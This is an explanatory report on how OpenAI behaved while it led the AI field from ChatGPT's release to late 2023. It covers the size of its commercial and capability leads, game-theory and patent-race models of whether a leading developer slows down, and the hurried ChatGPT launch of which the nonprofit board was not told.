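# How OpenAI behaved while it led the AI field, from ChatGPT to late 2023

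## OpenAI, its rivals and the size of its lead

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From then until about the end of 2023 it had the most widely used AI product in the world, and from March 2023 it had the strongest language model open to the public, GPT-4. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it is given, which lets it answer questions, draft essays or write computer code. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have hoped that a company with a clear lead would use part of it to be more cautious, since it could wait without falling behind. OpenAI's behavior in 2023 can show whether being ahead slowed it down.

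The answer depends partly on how far ahead OpenAI was, and "ahead" can mean several things. A company has a commercial lead when it has more users, revenue and paying customers than its rivals. It has a public capability lead when its best released model is better than any rival's. It has a private capability lead when its best model is better than any rival's, counting unreleased models on both sides. OpenAI's position looked very different on each measure.

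### The companies in late 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had realized that the research would need very large sums of money. As Fortune (2023) recounts, they created a for-profit subsidiary and capped the profit investors could take from it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed and controlled this subsidiary throughout.

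OpenAI had an unusual legal structure. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, describes how investors and employees put money into a limited partnership and signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern it in line with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Microsoft, the largest funder, held a minority stake in a company one level below the partnership. On paper, the board could put caution ahead of profit, and Microsoft had no vote to stop it.

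OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to Carpenter (2022), *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*, although at a trial in 2026 a lawyer for Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first backers, put the initial investment at $2 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder reported a further $10 billion in January 2023. Microsoft also supplied the computers, and OpenAI's finance chief later acknowledged in Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, that OpenAI had relied on a single provider of computing power at the time.

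According to a later account by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the profit cap also reflected a view of how the field would develop. In a letter published when the company was giving up the cap, he wrote that the structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" (OpenAI, 2025).

Google was the obvious rival. Its parent company, Alphabet, had two strong AI research groups, one inside Google and the other at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. A few days after ChatGPT appeared, Carpenter argued that Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out early projects that could damage trust or reduce its revenue from search and its other websites. Carpenter put that revenue at $149 billion for 2021.

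Anthropic was much smaller. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, with a declared focus on safety research. They knew OpenAI's methods well. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that members of the company's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model before ChatGPT. In late 2022 Anthropic had no product on general release.

Meta, Facebook's owner, ran a large research laboratory that shared many of its models with other researchers. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, it opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days of complaints about invented facts.

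### The models and how OpenAI made them

GPT-3, which dates from 2020, had more than 173 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic has described it as arguably the first modern large language model. OpenAI sold access to it mainly to software developers. Its successor was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has said it trained in about early 2022 as a "test run" for a rebuilt training system. ChatGPT was a free website where people could converse with a version of GPT-3.5, so it was a product rather than a model. The next model, GPT-4, was much stronger and could also accept images, although OpenAI did not offer that feature to the public at first.

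OpenAI made these models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word. Each wrong guess slightly changes the model's parameters. This stage uses most of the computing power and produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions like it, since both are plausible continuations of a document.

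Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Developers also use RLHF to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 indicate that a model's knowledge and problem-solving come mostly from pre-training, while post-training governs how it behaves with users. The base model and the finished version performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was much better. A company can therefore have a very capable model but no version it would be comfortable releasing, which makes unreleased models hard to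 compare.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks that accompanied the model's release. That was three months before ChatGPT came out and seven months before the public could use GPT-4.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and keeps it in-house |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 |
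| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion in OpenAI |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils a new Bing search engine that uses an OpenAI model |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases its first Claude model |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to users in the US and UK |
| July 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
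| 6 December 2023 | Google announces its Gemini models |
| 8 February 2024 | Google opens the largest one, Gemini Ultra, to paying users |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus |
| Late March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4 in a public ranking by user votes |

### The commercial lead

ChatGPT reached one million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). By January 2023, two months after launch, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, more than any consumer application had gained in so short a time. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, attributed this estimate to analysts at the bank UBS, who worked from website traffic data. The estimate does not distinguish regular users from people who were merely curious. No competing chatbot had an audience close to this size, and for most of the winter none of the large rivals offered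 a comparable product.

OpenAI took in only $28 million in 2022, according to The Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the company lost about $540 million that year, and that its revenue had reached $80 million a month by August 2023. By the end of December, monthly revenue was about $133 million.

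Press reports often gave the December figure as "$1.6 billion in annualized revenue". An annualized figure is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it shows how fast OpenAI was earning at the end of the year rather than how much it earned during the year. Friar's figure of $2 billion for 2023 is also annualized. Revenue for the calendar year was lower. According to a New York Times report based on OpenAI's financial documents, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), ChatGPT brought in $700 million in 2023, not counting sales to developers.

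Fortune (2024), citing the same documents, reported that OpenAI's monthly revenue was $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the start of 2023. That is an eighteenfold increase, so revenue in early 2023 was about $17 million a month. On that estimate, monthly revenue grew roughly eightfold during 2023.

The Decoder cited an outside estimate of $200 million in revenue for all of 2023, but ChatGPT alone earned more than three times as much. OpenAI led in users before it led in revenue. When it made its decisions in the first months of 2023, it had a huge audience, a large loss and no assurance that the audience would pay.

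OpenAI's lead was also in a new and still small market. Alphabet's $149 billion in revenue from search and related sites was more than five thousand times OpenAI's revenue in 2022. Google could trail in chatbots for a year or more without running short of money, while OpenAI depended on investors to pay its bills.

### The public capability lead

The test AI companies most commonly used to compare models in 2023 was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, from law to chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4 a score of 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The best competing language model in its comparison, Google's U-PaLM, scored 70.7%. Another Google model, Flan-PaLM, scored 75.2%, but OpenAI listed it separately among systems that may have been tuned for the test.

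GPT-4 got about 14 questions in a hundred wrong, and Flan-PaLM about 25. That 11-point gap is more significant because scores near the top of a scale are harder to improve. The margin varied widely between tests. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 67.0%, while the best rival language model, Google's PaLM, solved 26.2%. On a reading comprehension test, a specialized system beat GPT-4 by 88.4 points to 80.9. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on a test of school mathematics, although OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data had included part of that test's practice material.

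OpenAI chose the tests and ran its own model on them, so the scores call for some caution, but later events supported the general result. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, one of the best rival models released to the public in 2023, scored 78.5% on MMLU, still well below GPT-4.

The difference was less striking in ordinary use. OpenAI showed human raters answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 prompts that people had sent to its services, without saying which model wrote which. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. The company wrote that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and became clear only on harder tasks. Many users of a free chatbot would therefore not have noticed that a rival was a generation behind.

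Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in spring 2023, measures preferences of this sort across companies. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win about 64% of the votes.

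An OpenAI model held first place in the Arena until late March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking* gives the ratings as 1253 for Claude and 1251 for GPT-4. By the formula above, a two-point gap means voters would prefer Claude about 50.3% of the time, which is practically a tie. OpenAI regained first place within weeks with another version of GPT-4, though Claude stayed ahead on long requests.

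MMLU scores give nearly the same date for the end of OpenAI's lead. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0%, but that score came from a method that draws 32 attempts at each question. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under the simpler method used for GPT-4, which had scored 86.4%. Claude 3 Opus reached 86.8% under the simpler method in March 2024. The public capability lead that began with GPT-4 therefore arguably ended in February 2024, when Gemini Ultra became available, or in March, when Claude 3 did. Either way, it lasted about a year. Willison (2024) noted when the Arena ranking changed that GPT-4 was over a year old, "and it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

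The original GPT-4 also stayed in front for slightly less than that year. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 several times by March 2024, so Claude 3 Opus was competing with a newer version than the one released a year earlier.

### The private capability lead

The figures so far do not show how OpenAI compared with what its rivals had built but not released to the public. Google had been working on conversational models for years. It presented LaMDA, a dialogue model, in 2021, and by late 2022 had let only limited groups of outsiders try it. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a larger general-purpose model, in a research paper but did not open it to the public. In October 2022 Google's researchers described two improved versions of PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

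In the MMLU scores in OpenAI's own report, the models it chose as the strongest competition were ones that the public could not use. One of them, Google's Flan-PaLM, scored 75.2%, while GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, scored 70.0%. Google had already published its result when ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT's success did not prove that OpenAI had a better underlying model. The scores do not show that Google had a better chatbot in reserve, though, because exam scores mostly reflect pre-training, and much of what people liked about ChatGPT came from post-training and from a simple website that anyone could use.

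Anthropic was in a similar position. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, around the time OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models narrowed. This suggests that Claude was ahead of any publicly available model in 2022, although Anthropic gave no test scores with the statement and outsiders cannot check it.

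However, OpenAI had the strongest known model and had not yet released it. The company measured its 86.4% score on the GPT-4 base model, so the score is a fair guide to what it already had in August 2022. That put OpenAI about 11 points ahead of the best result Google had published by that autumn, a lead the public could not see during the seven months before GPT-4's release.

Once OpenAI had released GPT-4, its best model, its private lead could no longer exceed its public one, because the best model its rivals had built was always at least as good as the best they had released. Any strong unreleased model at Google or Anthropic would shrink OpenAI's private lead without changing its public lead. In May 2023 Google confirmed that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Its quality was unknown, and it would not affect the public rankings until Google released it.

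OpenAI could count its own users and test any model that a rival had released. For unreleased models it had mainly research papers to go on. A published score showed only the minimum a competitor could do, because papers appear months after the work and the company might have something better that it had not described. Companies were also disclosing less, which made it harder for them to judge the distance between them. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

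Evidence also suggested that a determined rival could catch up. Researchers at several companies had found that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data. OpenAI itself had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A well-funded competitor with good engineers, such as Google, could reasonably expect a much larger training run to bring it near GPT-4.

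It is harder to establish what OpenAI's leaders believed about Google at the time. In February 2023, as Microsoft unveiled its new Bing, Altman called Google's search engine "lethargic" (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator aims jab at ‘lethargic’ Google*). Nearly three years later, he sounded much less confident about that period. Silicon Canals reported him saying in an interview that if Google had decided to take OpenAI seriously in 2023, "they would have just been able to smash us". According to Fast Company Middle East's article on the same interview, Altman said this did not happen because Google was slow to put its advertising business at risk.

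Neither remark is good evidence of what OpenAI thought when it made its decisions. The jab at Google came during a partner's product launch, and the admission came with hindsight, in a month when Google was again a serious threat. The admission was also more about Google's resources than about any model it had in reserve. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's chief executive came to think the 2023 lead had depended on Google's hesitation, and a company that sees its lead that way has less reason to feel it can take its time.

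## How a lead might change a developer's speed

A lead can slow a developer down or speed it up. A company with no rival close behind has more time to test, and it may also lose its urgency. But it also has a position worth defending, and a quick release is one way to defend it. Researchers have modeled all of these effects, and their predictions differ partly because some models describe how many precautions a developer gives up, while others describe how hard it works on research.

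### Safety in a race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

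A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the follower has two options:

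- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower gets s(1 − e) on average.
- It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap it needs a safety level just under s − Δ. That is then the probability that its AI works, and so also its average payoff.

Overtaking pays only if s − Δ > s(1 − e). The right-hand side is s − se, so the condition simplifies to se > Δ, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's level is

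s = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give, although they do not write out the inequality.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win and just under 0.1 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.4 and get just under 0.4, more than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. With a gap of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, because the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.5 to win and would then get less than the 0.5 it gets when the leader succeeds.

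The model supports the hope that a lead makes room for caution, but only if the lead is large compared with the enmity. The model's leader uses all of that room for safety because it gains nothing else by waiting or hurrying. A real company might use it differently.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The formula requires both teams to know the gap, and the risk in the model depends heavily on what they know. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of about 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. The chance is zero if neither team knows even its own. In 2023 OpenAI could only guess at its private capability lead. A leader that overestimates a hidden rival will act as if Δ were small, just as it would if the rival really were close behind.

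In the model, there is also only one prize, and the race ends when somebody wins it. But OpenAI was selling a series of products. An early release could bring in users and revenue immediately, and a rival that came second could still build a better AI system the following year. Both facts give a leader reasons to hurry that are missing from the model.

Finally, a leader may not set its speed alone. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, which had its own interest in competing with Google in search and might not have waited even if OpenAI had wanted to.

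Teams in this model also choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, and a firm's maximum development speed is set to 1. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

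The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a number summarizing how dangerous it is to race on from the threshold. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint by both firms cannot be a stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to current positions. If it is above (1 − g)α, a race that never slows cannot be stable. In between, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader faces a rival that always races. Slowing until the rival catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once earns 0.3448, so the leader keeps racing. If the rival would slow down once level, the leader would do better to slow.

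In this model, a company with a lead holds back only if it also thinks the danger is serious and expects its rivals to do the same. Even in the outcome where firms show restraint, they race while capabilities are below the safety threshold, so a company that considered its current AI model fairly harmless would have no reason to hold back. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rivals react if they see its progress only when it deploys a model.

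Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similarly discouraging result about slowing down alone. In an illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories pass through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace. A leader that expects this may conclude that its own caution would add little to safety.

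There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" development, worth one step of progress, and "Unsafe" development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses, which were about the level of risk and personal attitudes to risk.

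In a further analysis of 338 participants, people who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This evidence is weak, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also disappeared among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. This suggests that what rivals do may matter more to a leading company than the size of its lead.

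### What economists expect of a leading firm

Economists have argued about leaders and innovation for decades, usually with patents in mind. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist safe from competition gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry would. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of this literature, explains that the monopolist already earns a profit from its old technology, which the new one partly replaces. For example, a monopolist that earns 10 a year and would earn 12 with a better product gains only 2. An outsider that earns nothing now and could earn 5 from the same product gains 5, so it has more reason to invest.

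Richard Gilbert himself had offered a reply with David Newbery in 1982. In their model, a monopolist faces an outsider who will get the invention if the monopolist does not. Suppose the monopolist would earn 12 if it won and 4 if it had to compete. Winning is then worth 8 to the monopolist and still only 5 to the outsider, so the leader has more reason to hurry. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, shows more generally that the monopolist will outbid the entrant if a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together.

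The reply depends on strong assumptions: the firm that spends most is nearly certain to win, the patent keeps everyone else out, and there is no other way into the market. Gilbert notes that Jennifer Reinganum showed that Arrow's conclusion holds when research is uncertain and the invention makes the old technology obsolete. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also assumes nobody can sell a patent afterwards.

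The assumption that rivals have no other way into the market is the most doubtful one for AI. Building GPT-4 did not stop Google or Anthropic from building something similar. Vickers analyzed a case where any one of several patents would let a rival enter. In a standard example with two firms that choose how much to produce, he calculated that buying up every patent is profitable only if there is exactly one. A company that leads in language models cannot expect to keep all rivals out by being first. It might still hope to win users and software developers before a rival has a comparable product, which is a reason to release products quickly as well as to do research quickly.

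Arrow's argument fits Google better than OpenAI. OpenAI had hardly any revenue in 2022 for a new model to replace, while Google had its search business to protect. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had an audience it could lose, which made it more like the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's reply.

Other models describe a race as it unfolds. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. In his thesis, Vickers solves a simple version in which the first firm to get a set number of research stages ahead wins. More effort makes a firm likely to finish its next stage sooner, but costs rise steeply with effort. The table gives the solution for a race that is not yet won, with effort as a percentage of each firm's effort when they are level.

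| Lead, in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader finishes the next stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 89% |

A lead of one stage does not slow the leader, though it discourages the follower. With a lead of two stages the leader halves its effort, and with a larger lead it makes almost no effort. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) likewise found that the leader does more research than the follower and that both speed up if the follower catches up. Kassab and Xie (2025) found much the same behavior in a laboratory version of such a race, where average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders, and lowest among followers.

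The pattern does not always hold. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research keeps raising a firm's chance of success. A leader can then rely on its accumulated knowledge while the follower spends more to catch up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that without uncertainty the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, so the size of its lead then has little effect on its pace.

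None of these patent models includes a danger to the public. The leader in these models slows down to save money, and an AI company that did the same could look cautious without having become more careful.

### Branwen on the wait for GPT-4

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made an informal version of the coasting argument to explain why OpenAI had taken so long to follow GPT-3, in a comment on a March 2023 post about the newly released GPT-4 on the forum LessWrong. Branwen was not surprised by the delay from 2020 to mid-2021, because OpenAI's staff were busy turning GPT-3 into a product and "had no genuine competition". Companies with comparable models were not releasing them. The first rival that developers could use through a public service, Jurassic-1, arrived in July 2021, and Branwen had never heard anyone call it noticeably better than GPT-3.

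Branwen did not think this explained the whole delay. Branwen guessed that GPT-4's training had begun only around February 2022, which seemed oddly late for such a fast-moving field. GPT-4 also looked like the obvious next step from GPT-3 rather than the product of three years of new ideas. Branwen wondered whether OpenAI was hiding a major advance or had lost time on a failed research approach.

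Another commenter in the same discussion gave a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI first had to build the systems to serve GPT-3 to customers, and then a new supercomputer to train a model with about a hundred times as much computing power. OpenAI's use of GPT-3.5 as a test run fits this account, and if it is right, weak competition explains less of the delay. Branwen's argument is plausible for 2020 and early 2021, but it is an outsider's inference, and it concerns when OpenAI built a model rather than how long it waited to release a finished one.

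### Four explanations for a slow release

A leading company may take a long time to release a model because it is being deliberately cautious, it feels less pressure to hurry, its product isn't ready, or it has too few chips to serve the public. More than one of these reasons can apply, and the length of the delay alone is not enough to tell which.

Of the possible reasons for holding a model back, a chip shortage is the easiest to check, because it should continue after the release. The company would limit how many requests each user can make, keep a waiting list or charge high prices, and then ease these restrictions as new computers arrived. It would also ration harmless products that need a lot of computing power. A chip shortage can't explain the delay if the company had plenty of spare capacity while it held the model back.

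If a release was delayed because the product was not ready, the version that existed when the delay began should be clearly less reliable, slower or too expensive to run, in ways that customers would notice, compared with the one that came out. This explanation is hard to distinguish from caution, because post-training makes a model both more useful and safer. Records of what staff were trying to fix would help, as would a comparison with low-risk products. If those took just as long, danger was probably not the main cause of the delay.

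A company that had slowed down because it faced less pressure would have produced little in the months before a rival's announcement, then sped up after it. But a company that had slowed down out of caution might speed up too. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that wants to avoid disaster still cuts its precautions when the gap closes. So a faster pace after a lead ends is consistent with both explanations.

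Distinguishing deliberate caution from other causes of delay requires knowing what the company did with the time. If it was being cautious, there should be evidence of tests that began before the release date was fixed and whose results could have postponed it. The best evidence would be that the company held back a model because of a risk it had identified, even though the model was ready to sell, the company had enough chips to run it, and a rival was about to release its own.

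## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI already had GPT-4, still unreleased, when it launched ChatGPT, but it hurried out a chatbot built on an older model. According to several accounts, it did so partly because it feared competitors.

### A stalled project and a two-week deadline

OpenAI had been working on the chatbot for most of the year. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces it to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked its conversational format and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI saw conversation mainly as a way to improve its models, because people's replies would show whether an answer had worked.

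Early testers were not enthusiastic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right data, and nearly dropped the project. In a trial with about 50 friends and relatives of the team, roughly 10% used the chatbot every day. The team only later took this as a good sign.

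GPT-4 was the main project by then. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023, together with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 within two weeks instead. ChatGPT was public thirteen days later. People with knowledge of the company told Roose that the plan changed because some executives worried rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4, and because an early release would bring in feedback that could improve the new model.

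In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao identifies the rival as Anthropic. She reports that OpenAI's executives heard a rumor that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and decided to ship their own within two weeks rather than wait for GPT-4. Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

Staff who built ChatGPT described to The Verge a more ordinary argument over when to release it. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4 because it was more capable, and others wanted a more polished product after seeing other companies' chatbots fail, including Meta's Galactica, which had just been withdrawn. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release, and two of the researchers involved, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, said Schulman had the deciding vote. Both Schulman and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly, which would have been a reason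 to release even without a competitor.

The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans to meet the deadline. Kim said that much of the system already existed but that its security vulnerabilities were untested, so the team spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find safety problems. The short deadline therefore probably limited the safety work more than the engineering. Software developers had been using GPT-3.5 since March, so OpenAI had some experience to draw on, but it had little experience with a free chatbot that anyone could use.

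### Whether to release it, and when

A year later, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team had spent an entire meeting, some weeks before the launch, on whether to release ChatGPT at all, according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview. He said people were not completely sure that it was "the right thing to do or something worth our time", and he did not describe the decision as a race. OpenAI had a limited number of GPUs, the chips that run these models, and thought of itself largely as a supplier of tools to developers and businesses. Altman favored "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about interacting with a model through text.

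Both accounts can be true. Lightcap described a debate over whether a chatbot was worth releasing, and the reports by Roose and Hao explain why it had to come out that month. A meeting held some weeks before the launch could well have come shortly before the order to staff, or even led to it. Altman could have believed in the chatbot and also wanted to be first. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an article published three years after the launch, describes him as wanting both to beat competitors and to see how people would use the tool.

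A rumor that a rival was about to launch would account for the hurry. Altman's enthusiasm does not explain the deadline very well, and the wish for feedback explains only some of it. Feedback could improve GPT-4 only if it arrived before GPT-4's release, but a launch in early December or January would still have left time for that. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship just before the winter holidays if he had known how big ChatGPT would be.

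The evidence for the rumor is weaker than the evidence for a general worry about competitors. Roose wrote only nine weeks after the launch and relied on anonymous sources, who in his account mentioned "rival companies" but did not single out Anthropic. The Anthropic detail comes from Hao. Lightcap spoke on the record, but as an executive he had an interest in presenting the launch as an experiment. Most likely, Altman and Schulman wanted to release a chatbot anyway, and fear of a competitor determined the date and the choice of the older model.

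Fundraising may also have been a motive. OpenAI was raising a large investment round when it launched ChatGPT, and Kahn noted that a cynic might link the two. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

### What OpenAI expected to happen

Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be so popular. In a poll on the company's internal messaging system, most employees guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic about a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two reports may describe different polls. ChatGPT passed one million users within five days, at least ten times the highest guess in the betting pool.

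OpenAI's servers were not ready for such numbers. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep, and users often saw a page saying that ChatGPT was at capacity. Frequent outages continued into the new year. The chip shortage that Lightcap mentioned had made executives hesitate, but it did not delay the launch, presumably because they were planning for a small audience.

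The company also presented the release modestly, with a blog post and a tweet from Altman. In the post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview" and said the purpose was to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or followed harmful instructions. Users who reported problems could enter a contest for up to $500 in credits. Fedus later said that the company "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

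OpenAI had a principled argument for working this way. Under an approach it called "iterative deployment", it would release a series of systems, learn from how people used and misused each one, and apply the lessons to the next. The post credited experience with GPT-3 and with Codex, a model that writes computer code, for some of ChatGPT's safety measures. On this view, releasing a weaker model before GPT-4 was a precaution. But the company gave itself only two weeks to prepare, which weakened the argument.

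OpenAI worried about being upstaged even though its employees expected few users. This is a little odd, because a company that expects 50,000 visitors has no obvious reason to care whether a rival gets them first. Executives may have expected more than their staff did. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention, which still implies a considerable success. On launch day, he was already predicting that language interfaces would become a big deal, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Or the executives may have cared less about the general public than about researchers, developers and investors, who would notice which company came first even if nobody else did.

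The low expectations also affect how much blame OpenAI deserves for what followed. Its leaders were familiar with the danger of setting off a race. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that Altman, Brockman and the other founders had believed in the early years that they should avoid starting an arms race (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). But people who expected at most 100,000 users in a week had little reason to think that this release would start one.

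### What the board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could in principle put caution ahead of profit, had no say in the launch. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Altman and Brockman sat on the board and obviously knew, so her complaint concerns the directors who did not work at the company.

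Toner repeated the point in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that she had found out about the release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she took this as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board do its job.

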